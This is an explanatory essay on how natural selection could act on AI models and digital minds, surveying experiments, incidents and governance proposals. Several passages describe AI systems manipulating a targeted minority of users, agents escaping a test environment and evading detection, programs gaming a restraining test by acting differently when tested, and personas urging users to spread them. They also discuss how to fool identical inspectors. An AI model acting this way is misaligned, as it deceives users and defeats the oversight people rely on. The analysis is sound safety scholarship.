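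Experiments suggest that the covariance is often positive. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) reports that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In its experiments, 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed real conflicts from their lives, rated the sycophantic answers as better, trusted them more and were more willing to use the model again. They also became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. Of these effects, willingness to use the model again matters most for copying, because returning users pay for more instances.

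Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom rewarded manipulation (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). Even when only 2% of users did so, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else. A developer who tested such a model on ordinary users would have seen little wrong. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it does.

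Users can also keep a model running after its developer wants to retire it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and many users protested that they had lost a companion or a writing partner. OpenAI restored the model for paying customers within days. In February 2026, after reporting that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT despite more protests.

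This resembles Hendrycks's prediction that AIs will last longer if people find it painful to switch them off. The model didn't need to have any wish to survive. Users' attachment kept GPT-4o running for about six more months, though with fewer and fewer instances, and the developer made the final decision.

Market shares can change much faster than in the example of A and B. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic's share of what companies spend on access to language models rose from 12% in 2023 to 40% in 2025, while OpenAI's fell from 50% to 27%. The ratio of Anthropic's share to OpenAI's grew about sixfold in those two years. A would need about 35 rounds to gain that much on B. Menlo Ventures is an investor in Anthropic, and it based its figures on surveys and its own modeling. The analytics firm Similarweb reported that ChatGPT's share of visits to AI chatbot websites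 fell from about 87% to 65% in the year to January 2026, while the share of Google's Gemini rose from about 6% to 22%.

We can't tell from these figures whether anyone chose a model for its values. Menlo Ventures attributes much of Anthropic's growth to its models' skill at programming, and Google can promote Gemini through products that people already use. If programmers chose Claude because it writes good code, the priority it gives to ethical responsibility spread by hitchhiking with that skill. Spending and visits are also only rough measures of the number of instances.

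Customers may do less of the choosing than the totals suggest. In a mid-2025 Menlo Ventures survey, only 11% of companies had changed supplier in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from their existing supplier. So for most companies, the supplier had decided what the next model would be like.

### Copying without permission

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks in one case, where AIs copy themselves without supervision, vary, and compete for computers and money. The AIs best at surviving and taking resources would then multiply. They call this going feral and think it could gravely endanger human societies. But they add that escaped AIs might not evolve blindly, since intelligent ones could plan their own successors. In that case the planners' values would matter more than the conditions of the competition.

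The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured some of the skills that unauthorized copying would require, including obtaining computing power, getting hold of a model's weights, setting up a copy and keeping it running. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute reported that the best models' success rate on these tests rose from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025.

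The tests took place in controlled and simplified settings, and the institute thought that a real attempt was unlikely to succeed at that time. Success rates on separate tasks also overstate the chance of completing the whole sequence. If a model had a 60% chance of success at each of four steps, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. Each copy would then need about eight attempts to replace itself, and if copies were deleted before making that many, the population would die out.

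Müller and colleagues describe the situation as more urgent. They cite a 2025 experiment in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and a 2026 one in which models made unauthorized copies by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They accept that evolution didn't produce these abilities, but argue that it could take over once AIs have them. One reader of Boudry's second essay points to a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The reader sees self-preservation and replication in how the agents avoided detection. The incident shows that agents can act outside their developer's control for days, but natural selection would also require copies that last, differ from one another and pass on their differences. Feral AIs could do great damage without meeting those conditions, but they wouldn't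 evolve.

If such copies did arise, attempts to delete them would select for whatever helped some escape, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Boudry accepts this and thinks people would probably never get rid of feral AIs completely. But he expects a long contest like the one between viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AIs helping to hunt the feral ones, and he points out that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He acknowledges in a note that humans drove many large animals to extinction, but says those animals had no intelligent allies. So on his account, people's safety depends on having domesticated AIs that are about as capable as the feral ones and still do what their breeders want.

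## Check the estimate against populations that have been observed

Nobody has yet reported feral AIs that evolve, but researchers have watched simpler programs copy themselves for many generations. Since 2024 they have also run small societies of language-model agents in which successful agents seed the next generation, and chatbot users have spread prompts and personas from one model to another. None of these populations fully tests the estimate, because researchers usually built in some of Lewontin's conditions (variation, heredity and differences in copying). What we can learn from each population depends on who supplied each condition.

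### Programs that copy themselves

Around 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray wrote Tierra, a system that began with a single 80-instruction program that did nothing but copy itself. Tierra flipped bits at random, gave each program a share of processor time, and deleted programs, mostly the oldest, when memory filled up. Programs could run one another's instructions but not overwrite them.

Before long, Ray found programs only 45 instructions long that had lost their copying code and ran a neighbor's instead. These parasites multiplied quickly because they were short, but they couldn't reproduce without hosts. Resistant hosts appeared next, and then programs that captured the parasites' processor time to copy themselves.

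Ray imposed variation by setting the mutation rate, and heredity by writing an ancestor that copied itself. He didn't score the programs, so differences in copying arose from how each program used limited memory and time. Tierra's programs had no values. Still, the parasites confirm that when programs share the machinery for copying, a variant that relies on others to supply it can spread, like the free rider in lineage B's training fund.

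In Avida, a later system, programs live on a grid and can earn extra processor time by performing tasks. For *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001), Claus Wilke and colleagues started 40 pairs of Avida populations from 40 ancestors. The two populations in a pair had the same environment, but one had four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 pairs, the most common program from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. When the researchers made these two programs compete, the faster one won at low mutation rates and the slower one won at high rates.

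The slow programs won because mutations did them less harm. Suppose 90% of mutations ruin the fast program and 50% ruin the slow one. If each copy has an average of U independent mutations, the share of working copies is e^(−0.9U) for the fast program and e^(−0.5U) for the slow one. Copying 1.5 times as fast makes up for the fast program's greater losses only while U is below about 1. Wilke told Caltech that organisms can, in a way, trade replication speed for robustness.

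Robustness can also evolve gradually. In *Evolution of robustness in digital organisms*, Edlund and Adami found that as programs adapted to a high mutation rate, the average mutation did less harm, until in many cases up to 30% of mutations had no effect.

File copying introduces almost no mutations, so the closest equivalent to mutation in digital minds is retraining. If retraining spoils 20% of A's copies but only 10% of B's, A leaves 80 usable copies for every 85.5 that B leaves, so B outgrows A despite its spending on art. Selection could therefore favor values that survive retraining, even if they slow reproduction somewhat.

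### Programs that got around a test

In another Avida experiment, a population adapted to a test meant to restrain it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that the computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to study robustness without letting programs copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

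Copying rates stayed level for a while, then rose. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Some mutants stopped copying when they received those inputs, passed the test, and copied quickly everywhere else. After he made the test inputs as random as the normal ones, programs that performed a speed-boosting task only some of the time began to spread. A program that performed the task half the time had about a 50% chance of passing the test, and could then use the task to copy faster in the main population. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying rates in the main population and deleting any program that copied faster than its ancestors.

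Ofria's programs had no motives, but they spread in the same way as the rare selfish minds in the previous section's example. Random mutation made some programs behave differently in the test, and the test selected for them.

Lehman and colleagues describe similar results from GenProg, which repairs faulty software by breeding variants of it. When researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used none. In another test, which compared each program's output with target files, one program deleted the files. The scoring code then gave every program in the population a perfect score, so selection stopped because there were no longer any differences in fitness.

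GenProg's users imposed all three conditions, including the score that decided which programs to copy. These cases show what selection can do, but not how often, because Lehman and colleagues asked for surprising stories and chose 32 from 90 submissions.

### Societies of language-model agents

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, ran an early experiment of this kind. Twelve agents started with 10 units each and met in random pairs for 12 rounds. One agent in each pair decided how much to give, and the other received double that amount. After the game, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies, wrote their own, and joined the next game. This continued for ten generations.

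Every agent in a run used the same weights, so agents inherited only a short written strategy. The results still depended on the weights. Societies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more generous, those of GPT-4o agents became less so, and those of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents changed little. Even with Claude, cooperation took hold in only three of five runs. The first generation gave away an average of 50% to 54% of its resources in those three runs and 44% and 47% in the other two, so small differences at the start may have had a large effect.

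In Price equation terms, generosity could have risen because generous agents survived more often or because new agents wrote more generous strategies than the ones they had read. Vallinder and Hughes found signs of both. In the best Claude run, the survivors were increasingly generous in six generations, compared with two in the best GPT-4o run. Claude's new agents were also often more generous than the survivors, while GPT-4o's were often less generous. The experiment couldn't separate the two effects. The agents also knew that only the best-performing half would survive, so some may have planned for that.

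### A market with a control group

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) dealt with both problems. Their populations had 20 agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 a round for answering an arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers. One market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer. Another had no fine for mistakes but charged agents 1 unit for each token (short piece of text) they produced. When an agent went bankrupt, its replacement received a rewritten version of the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote the prompts was told the rules of the market.

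A third group had no payments. In each round, the researchers removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents. Any steady trend in this group would come from rewriting, which belongs to the transmission term. Each group had ten runs of 25 rounds.

| Group | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founding lineages left, of 20 |
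|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for mistakes | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 |
| No selection | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 |

The market that charged for tokens put no price on accuracy, but accuracy collapsed because agents that wrote less also reasoned less. The prompts that survived were instructions to be silent and answer quickly. Across all the agents, accuracy correlated with the number of tokens at 0.82. This resembles the hitchhiking described earlier, except that the way the model works links the two traits, so rewriting the prompt can't easily separate them.

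Accuracy in the third group, the control, rose by 29 points without any selection. This might be due to chance over ten runs, but Claude might also tend to rewrite prompts in a way that encourages more careful work. Rewriting could therefore account for part of the 57-point rise in the market with fines, though probably less than half, because that market replaced only about 19 agents per run, compared with 48 in the control group. The market with token charges also replaced about 48, so it is easier to compare with the control, and selection there evidently overcame any tendency toward careful prompts.

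Arithmetic accuracy is a skill, not a value, but the prompts were partly about priorities, such as putting accuracy before speed. The experiment shows that selection can change such priorities within 25 rounds, though the markets were extreme. In the market with fines, the average agent at the starting accuracy of 37% lost 215 units a round and would go bankrupt in about five rounds. That is a much harsher penalty than B's 5%.

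### When selfishness pays

Other experiments have let cooperative and selfish attitudes compete directly. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, had four models write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each side gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does than if both do. He then simulated populations of 12 agents. In each step, agents with higher payoffs are more likely to be copied, and the copy replaces a random agent. The copy inherits its parent's attitude and draws its strategies from those the model wrote for that attitude. This repeats until all 12 agents have the same attitude.

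When the three attitudes started out equally common, aggression took over in 2% to 27% of simulations, depending on the model and how the researcher asked for strategies. With no selection, it would have taken over in 33%. Aggressive strategies earned only 45% to 93% as much as cooperative ones, so most were at a bigger disadvantage than B.

But the result was fragile. In another test, eight of the 12 agents started out aggressive and random errors reversed 10% of moves. Aggression took over in about 65% of simulations on average, close to the 67% expected without selection. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest figure, 77%, only 10 percentage points above that expected rate.

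Larger groups produced a worse outcome. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users, each with an AI assistant whose attitude was "collective" or "selfish". In each generation, every user compared payoffs with a random other user and might copy that user's choice of model and attitude. Users copied higher earners only slightly more often than lower earners. By the paper's formula, a payoff lead of a tenth of the possible range gives an advantage of about 5% per generation, the same as A's advantage over B.

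In one of the three games, players can contribute to a fund that doubles the money and divides it equally among the group. After 2,000 generations, 40% of users had the collective attitude in groups of four, but only 11% did in groups of 64. Groups of four achieved 65% of the possible gain in total payoff, and groups of 64 achieved 4%. The collective attitude also did worse in larger groups in the other two games, with final shares of 9% and 19%.

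Two effects help explain this. A player who contributes 1 unit gets back half of it in a group of four but only 1/32 of it in a group of 64. The mix of users also varies more by chance between small groups. If half of all users have the collective attitude, about one in 16 groups of four will consist entirely of such users and do very well, while nearly all groups of 64 will be close to evenly split. Cooperation spreads when cooperators mostly meet each other, as with the altruists who paired with their own type.

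Rules can also change the result. *CoopEval* (2026) had different models play games with mechanisms such as contracts and reputations, then calculated how each model's share of the population would change if better-performing models became more common. Selection raised the frequency of cooperative outcomes to between 90% and 100%. In one game with contracts, a Qwen model started with the second-best results and finished with the second-worst, perhaps because the models it did well against had become rare. The preliminary study *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) also found that higher punishment costs moved the whole population to cooperative strategies.

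These results don't support a general rule that selection makes agents selfish, or a fixed ranking of developers. GPT-4o's societies were the least cooperative in Vallinder and Hughes's game, while GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative model in Zúñiga Bolívar's. But in two of Willis and colleagues' games with groups of 64, selfish assistants running GPT-5.4 Mini made up 65% to 80% of users.

| Study | What successful agents passed on | Where the differences came from | What decided who was copied |
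|---|---|---|---|
| Vallinder and Hughes | A written strategy | New agents' own wording | Survival of the richest half |
| Pilgrim and colleagues | A system prompt | A model that rewrote prompts | Profits and bankruptcy |
| Zúñiga Bolívar | An attitude | The researcher's starting mix | Game payoffs |
| Willis and colleagues | A choice of model and attitude | A starting mix and rare random changes | Imitation of higher earners |
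| *CoopEval* | A choice of model | The researchers' starting mix | A formula based on payoffs |

The researchers imposed all three conditions in every row. They set up the copying, supplied or requested the differences, and wrote the rule that turned success into copies. They did not decide in advance which strategies or attitudes would succeed.

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), simulated agents foraged for energy and could spend it on reproducing. They reproduced without being told to, mostly soon after reaching the required minimum of 150 units of energy. The paper suggests that the models have a drive to reproduce, but they may simply have chosen the expected move, since the simulation offered reproduction as an option and their training text includes material about games and animals. The agents also started out identical, so differences in how they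 reproduced don't show that any value was heritable.

### Personas that spread between users

In 2025 Adele Lopez studied chatbots outside the laboratory, where no experimenter imposes conditions on them. She searched hundreds of Reddit accounts, and perhaps thousands, to find out what chatbots were persuading people to do. Her article *The Rise of Parasitic AI* describes what she calls spiral personas. CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, another version of the article, describes people who post on behalf of AIs that claim to be sentient and have a quasi-religious interest in "The Spiral" and recursion. Some of these personas encouraged their users to "awaken" more of them. *Persona Parasitology*, a later essay, says that they spread through "seeds" and "spores", which are texts that can bring out a similar persona in another chat or another model.

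Lopez documented that people post such texts and that personas with similar interests have appeared among many users. It is still conjecture that the personas evolve by natural selection. They may resemble each other because the same model weights produce the same themes for many people independently, rather than because one persona descends from another. Lopez's method also favored personas whose users post about them and would have missed any that never led anyone to post. This may partly explain why a high proportion of the personas she found promote their own spread.

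Users' motives are also uncertain. One commenter on *The Rise of Parasitic AI* suggests that users may believe they are helping sentient beings in a precarious position, which would be misguided altruism rather than parasitism. The motive makes little difference for selection, since a text that inspires pity can spread as well as one that manipulates, though it does affect which texts spread. *Persona Parasitology* considers what else the comparison with parasites would predict. One possible prediction is that a persona should leave few copies if it quickly drives its user away from the internet.

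Of the three conditions, variation clearly arose unaided, since users and models keep producing new texts. Differences in copying probably did too, though nobody has counted copies. Heredity is the least certain, but someone could test it by pasting different seeds into fresh chats and asking judges to match each persona to its seed. If chats without a seed produced similar personas as often, the seeds would be passing on very little.

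In 2026 writers on AI safety extended the idea to "personality self-replicators", which would be agents whose character lies mostly in a few text files, such as instructions, a personality description, and memories. Such an agent could copy its files to another computer and connect them to any sufficiently capable model, so it wouldn't need to steal a model's weights. Edits to the files would create variation, and agents that were better at spreading, or more inclined to, would become more common. Unlike viruses, the agents could also redesign themselves on purpose.

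This forecast concerns lineages that could arise, and its weak point is again heredity, because different models can act differently on the same files. When Willis and colleagues asked for "collective" strategies in the game with the shared fund, Claude Haiku 4.5's strategies cooperated 68% of the time across all possible histories of play in a small group, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's cooperated 39% of the time. A persona that moved from the Claude model to the Gemini model could therefore become much less cooperative even if its files stayed the same. Staying with one model would preserve its values better but leave it dependent on that model's developer.

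### The measurement that is missing

A study of coding agents may be the closest anyone has come to measuring how a value affects fitness. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 5 short statements of values and had them improve a program over 15 sessions of up to 30 minutes each. Some agents received a statement favoring openness to change, with an instruction to prefer bold changes to safe ones. Others received an opposite statement favoring conservation, a statement that they had no values, or irrelevant text of a similar length. Each version had ten runs on each of six tasks.

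Openness beat conservation in about 79% of comparisons, and the irrelevant text made little difference. If an owner paired agents at random after each run and replaced the lower scorer with a copy of the higher scorer, that advantage would take openness from 1% to 99% of the population in about 16 rounds, compared with 179 rounds for A. At seven and a half hours per run, the 16 rounds would take five days.

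That figure is an illustration, because none of the agents in the study left copies. The effect also varied with the task and the model. A statement of concern for others raised scores for packing circles into a square but lowered them for the number puzzle 2048. The advantage of openness over conservation disappeared with the smaller model Claude Haiku. On the one task where the agents could revise their own values, score differences between the groups shrank by about two-thirds. In a population that could revise its values, the original statement might therefore lose much of its effect before selection had finished acting on it.

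On heritability, Vo and colleagues followed a preference for owls through ten generations of models, but the preference did not affect how many students each teacher had. Pilgrim and colleagues combined inheritance with differences in copying, but the trait they studied was accuracy rather than a value, and they set the replacement rule themselves. They have published their data, so someone could at least calculate how closely new agents' accuracy follows their parents'.

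No study has yet measured both the heritability of a value and its effect on fitness in agents that copy themselves freely. Researchers would have to let agents decide when to copy themselves and what resources to use, test each agent's values through its behavior, count its copies, and test the copies in the same way. That would give z, w and Δz for every agent, so the 5% difference between A and B could be estimated instead of assumed.

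## Identify what would slow or stop selection

The gap between A and B, whatever its size, changes the population only while the conditions for selection hold. Someone could try to remove those conditions by making the minds alike, breaking the link between their values and their number of copies, or ending the competition for computers. All of these measures need an enforcer, and under some, anyone who could evade enforcement would gain a lot.

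### Running only one kind of mind

If every computer ran the same template, selection would have no differences to act on. A government that controlled all the computers could arrange this by deleting every other template. A ban on altered copies would only stop new lineages from appearing. If A and B both existed when the ban began, A would still outgrow B.

Checksums would make such a ban easy to enforce at the moment of copying, but the ban would not cover changes that come later through learning. Bostrom suggests handling these with "safety pacts," in which a mind, before modifying itself, gives someone it trusts the power to reverse the change if the earlier mind would not have approved. An emulation could appoint a copy of itself made before the change. A pact helps a mind that wants to keep its values, but it would not restrain one that already wants as many copies as possible.

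For that reason, Bostrom gives prevention only a supporting role. He thinks it makes sense where the harm is clear and prevention would sacrifice little, as with a law against building powerful AIs with goals hostile to human values. But prevention has to work almost every time, since a single A mind can found a lineage that takes over.

### Limiting the number of copies

Under a strict quota of one copy per mind per round, w is 1 for every mind, so the selection term of the Price equation is zero whatever the minds value. Giving each lineage a fixed share of computing power has a similar effect between lineages. If A and B each have 500 computers permanently, B can use as many of its computers for art as it likes without losing any to A. Competition continues inside each lineage, though, so a free rider can still spread through B's 500 computers.

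Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, defend limits on copying by imagining that people could pour garden waste into a machine and get a baby every few minutes. Some people would have enormous numbers of children they couldn't support, and the welfare system would go bankrupt, so societies would probably restrict reproduction. If that would be acceptable, a similar restriction may be acceptable for digital minds. The government could require parents to post a bond that covers their offspring's needs, or hand out permits by quota.

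A bond slows growth and protects the welfare budget, but it doesn't change which lineage wins. Suppose a copy costs 1 unit to run and the bond is another 9. A and B can then each afford a tenth as many copies as before, but B still leaves 95 for every 100 that A leaves. A quota can stop selection, but only if nobody can sell permits. Otherwise, A can outbid B for them with the money that B spends on art.

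Voting rules matter too, because a majority could repeal the quota. In a country of 1,000 voters, one voter who made 1,000 copies could outvote everybody else. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that the creator might have to share one vote with all the copies. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) adds that a government might limit the political power of illegal copies, which would reduce the incentive to make them. Bostrom and Shulman also want rules on reproduction for the sake of the copies, because a firm that makes minds for profit, unlike most parents, may not care whether those minds have good lives.

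Quotas depend heavily on inspection. Suppose every mind leaves one copy per round, except in one lineage whose minds secretly leave two. Because the others obey the quota, that lineage grows from one mind in a thousand to half the population in about ten rounds. To make it shrink, inspectors would have to find and delete more than half of its copies every round.

Bostrom and Shulman think that society must be able to govern what happens on any computer that could run a digital mind, including privately owned ones. To protect the owner's privacy, the inspector could be a digital mind that reports whether a crime is taking place and then deletes its memories of the visit. Its source code could be published so that anyone could check it. Encryption might still hide illegal copies. Punishment may also fail to deter minds that are willing to die for their group, so courts might have to punish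 the whole group or the people who created it.

### Taxing some minds and subsidizing others

Bostrom prefers taxing mental outsourcing to banning it. A ban would sacrifice a lot of useful work, whereas a tax would leave outsourcing in place where it brings the greatest returns. The government could also subsidize eudaemonic agents, the minds that keep their consciousness and hobbies. He rejects the complaint that subsidies would help the unfit, because laws and institutions already help determine which minds are fit. He doesn't want to eliminate the other minds. If robots without feelings increased total wealth by enough, they could own property and still leave eudaemonic agents better off.

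In the running example, suppose each instance earns 100 and the government taxes A instances to pay for copies of B. When the two are equally common, a tax of 2.5 on each A instance is enough to keep their shares equal, because 97.5 per instance then goes to copying on both sides. When B has only a tenth of the computers, nine A instances support each B instance, so a tax of 0.5 is enough. In general, a tax of 5q keeps B's share at q. A government could therefore preserve a small minority of B minds at very little cost to everyone else.

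The tax collector has to be able to tell A instances from B instances. With equal shares, an A instance that passes for a B instance avoids the tax, collects the subsidy and buys no art, so 102.5 goes to copying its kind, compared with 97.5 for honest minds. The subsidy then selects for A instances that are good at passing for B. The government could pay for art directly when shown receipts, but then A instances would buy art too, so the policy would preserve art but not the love of it.

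Bostrom doubts that people who value eudaemonic agents would support them without a government. Others might rob these agents, or their values might change. The agents' survival is also a public good. A million people may all want such minds to exist in the distant future, but each person's contribution makes almost no difference, so everyone spends the money on something else. The minds then disappear, although everyone would have preferred to pay into a fund that saved them.

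### Bostrom's argument for a singleton

A government can tax only the minds it governs. If one country taxes fast copiers and its neighbor doesn't, the neighbor's economy may grow faster, and selection then acts on the countries. This leads Bostrom to conclude that only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the top level, could control the process. His argument assumes that competition would by default favor minds without the qualities people value:

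1. If some minds keep costly pleasures while others give them up to make more copies, the others will take over.
2. To stop this, somebody must either prevent such minds from arising or change the "fitness function", meaning the conditions that determine how many copies each kind leaves.
3. Prevention isn't enough, because some people already have the dangerous preferences and others could acquire them.
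4. A local power that changes the fitness function makes itself less productive. Its rivals outgrow it, and it must abandon its policy or lose its influence.
5. Only a singleton can keep the policy in force, because it has no outside rivals.

A singleton could be a world democracy, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance, or a shared moral code with a means of enforcement. It could leave most activities unrestricted and allow experiments, since it could step in later if one went wrong. Bostrom doesn't claim to know that competition would have bad results by default, and he warns that a singleton could make oppression global and permanent.

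Shulman makes a similar argument about national rules on emulations. Suppose an unregulated economy doubles every three weeks and a regulated one every four. If they start at the same size, the unregulated economy is about 20 times as large after a year. Shulman expects that other countries might drop their rules to avoid falling behind, or that the unregulated country might impose its values on them, possibly by force.

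### When local restraint could survive

Bostrom's argument is weakest where he concludes that local restraint leads to defeat. He acknowledges in a note that strict enforcement of property rights might limit the damage to resources that eudaemonic agents never owned. A country of B minds could then keep its computers and its art, even as its share of all resources fell. It would lose the race for unclaimed resources, most of which are in space. Bostrom and Shulman want countries to supplement the Outer Space Treaty to reduce the risk of conflict over these resources. If countries agreed how to divide them before the race began, the country of B minds wouldn't need to compete for them.

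But somebody would have to enforce that division. A body strong enough to protect every owner would count as a singleton on Bostrom's broad definition, and so would a stable alliance of the leading powers. The conclusion that only a singleton can stop selection is then true almost by definition, and it gives little reason to favor a world government over a treaty. We can test whether the conclusion has more content than that by asking whether a restrained country could survive by defending itself.

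Suppose A and B are now countries of equal size that own their computers. B's rules reduce its growth rate by a fraction c, and an attacker needs k times the defender's resources to win. A can conquer B once A's resources have doubled log₂(k)/c times.

| Cost of B's restraint (c) | Attacker needs 3 times the resources | 10 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 158 doublings | 332 | 664 |
| 5% | 32 | 66 | 133 |
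| 20% | 8 | 17 | 33 |
| 50% | 3 | 7 | 13 |

The loosest growth limit considered earlier allowed A 133 doublings. If restraint slows B's growth by 1%, B can survive all 133 with a threefold advantage in defense. If it slows B by 5%, B needs roughly a hundredfold advantage. If it slows B by 50%, even a hundredfold advantage protects B for only 13 doublings, which take less than a year if A doubles every three weeks. Bostrom's last step therefore holds when restraint slows B a lot, but it can fail when restraint slows B only slightly and defense is strong.

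The table assumes that armies are proportional to economies and that B can defend itself. Threatening to retaliate may not protect B. Shulman imagines a country that could destroy its rival in a surprise attack but would lose 90% of its population to retaliation. That would be a disaster for ordinary people, but a superorganism might regard the losses as no worse than routine deletion, because it could replace the dead as it built new computers with what it captured.

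Restraint can also be a competitive advantage. Bostrom makes an exception for local rules that happen to maximize a country's productivity, and rules against fraud or software piracy might come close to doing so. The case for a singleton is strongest for values that never bring such an advantage.

### Copies that enforce agreements

Without a world government, rival countries would need a way to check that each was keeping an agreement. Shulman suggests that lineages of identical copies could do this. A government could use billions of copies of one tested emulation as police, officials and soldiers, perhaps one for each of the other residents, and reset them often to keep them loyal. These copies could enforce limits on copying or a democratic constitution, but they could equally well maintain a permanent tyranny.

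Two countries that distrust each other could form joint inspection teams with members from both governments' lineages. An open-source program would protect the team from tampering. Every member could inspect what the team's sensors recorded and raise the alarm independently. Messages would be public, and short enough to prevent hidden codes. The countries would regularly reset the inspectors to saved states to keep them from remembering military secrets and passing them on.

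Bostrom and Shulman call AIs that enforce agreements "treaty bots" and explain how they might fail. If two countries design a bot together, the more skilled one might hide a flaw that the other can't find. The less skilled country could instead design the bot and let the other inspect it, but it might not be able to build a good enough one. A country could more easily build enforcers for use at home, since it might already trust their developers. AI may help less with reaching an agreement than with enforcing it, because either side can still hold out for better terms.

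Identical inspectors are also vulnerable to the same tricks. Bostrom and Shulman point out that an attacker could experiment on copies of a mind to find a weakness, then exploit it in the whole clan. If ten inspectors each miss a violation 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, all ten miss it about once in ten billion cases. If they are exact copies looking at the same evidence, they may all miss it 10% of the time. A team drawn from several lineages would be harder to fool, but establishing that each lineage was loyal would take more work.

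Selection may also act before countries reach an agreement. Shulman thinks competition could push lineages into risky experiments on their own minds, leaving the survivors with inhuman values by the time they agree to stop competing. He therefore recommends choosing and testing the first emulations carefully, hoping that benevolent ones will form the later superorganisms.

In January 2026 Forethought, a research organization, published two papers that consider who might do the enforcing: *AGI and World Government*, by the philosopher William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, and *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people can.) A world government could enforce a copying quota everywhere, and so could a convention if enough countries joined and allowed inspections. Either would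 need to know which computers to inspect first, and Rana and Singh's proposed measurable thresholds might help.

### How exact copying could preserve values indefinitely

Once an enforcer exists, exact copying could keep its values in place for as long as anyone maintains the hardware. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued this in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). They call a feature of the world locked in if, before a certain time, people were notably uncertain how it would turn out in the long run, and afterward they were much less uncertain.

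MacAskill summarizes their argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Suppose one country dominates the world and wants to keep its constitution forever. It trains an AGI that understands the constitution and aims to enforce it. The country designs all police and military AIs to obey the constitution and to consult this AGI when the meaning is unclear. It also stores copies of the AGI's weights in several places, and occasionally reloads the original to check whether the working versions still have their original goals. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

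Storing an original copy is easier than using it to check the working versions. If each of ten sites loses its copy in one century out of a hundred, and the other sites then replace it, all ten fail in the same century about once in 10²⁰ centuries, as long as the failures are independent. But a reloaded original has no information about events after it was saved, so it needs a briefing, and a working version whose goals had changed could give it a misleading one. The same weights can also behave differently in new circumstances, so preserving the file doesn't guarantee the same decisions.

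Exact copying doesn't protect a lineage's share of the population either, as B's decline showed. To remain a major influence, a value also needs something to protect its share, such as an enforcer, secure property or strong defenses.

A singleton that settled space would face this problem with its colonists. Bostrom suggests giving them a basic desire to obey its laws and to pass that desire on, and raising the standard of checks as technology improves, so that the chance of defection approaches zero. The chance would have to fall quickly. If 1% of colonies defect in every generation, only about 37% of lines of descent are still loyal after 100 generations. If the chance starts at 1% and halves each generation, about 98% stay loyal forever. If it falls only as 1% divided by the generation number, every line eventually defects, although this takes an extremely long time.

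MacAskill describes other ways to preserve values. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A later dictator might not need to spy on citizens designed to sincerely approve of the regime. Even without a dictator, people could design their successors to share the moral views of the day. If moral progress depends on new generations that don't fully inherit their parents' views, designing successors this way could end it.

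MacAskill isn't confident that such events will occur. He expects this century to reduce the variance in the future's expected value by about a third, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover. Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* names lock-in as one of the weakest parts of the blog's argument that this century could shape the very long run, and describes the blog's main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy". That discussion relied partly on informal notes by Riedel, who later developed the argument with Finnveden and Shulman.

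### Should anyone stop it?

The case for stopping selection depends partly on whether selection tends to produce good values. Bostrom argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, that evolution's past success is good reason to trust it in the future. That success may have been luck. If life died out before producing intelligent observers on 99.9% of the planets where it began, observers on the remaining planets would still look back on an unbroken record of progress, so our own record is weak evidence that progress is the usual outcome. Even if past progress was almost inevitable, future conditions may reward different traits. Bostrom also points out that the fitter form of life need not be the better one, since a plague that killed every mammal would have proved fitter than mammals.

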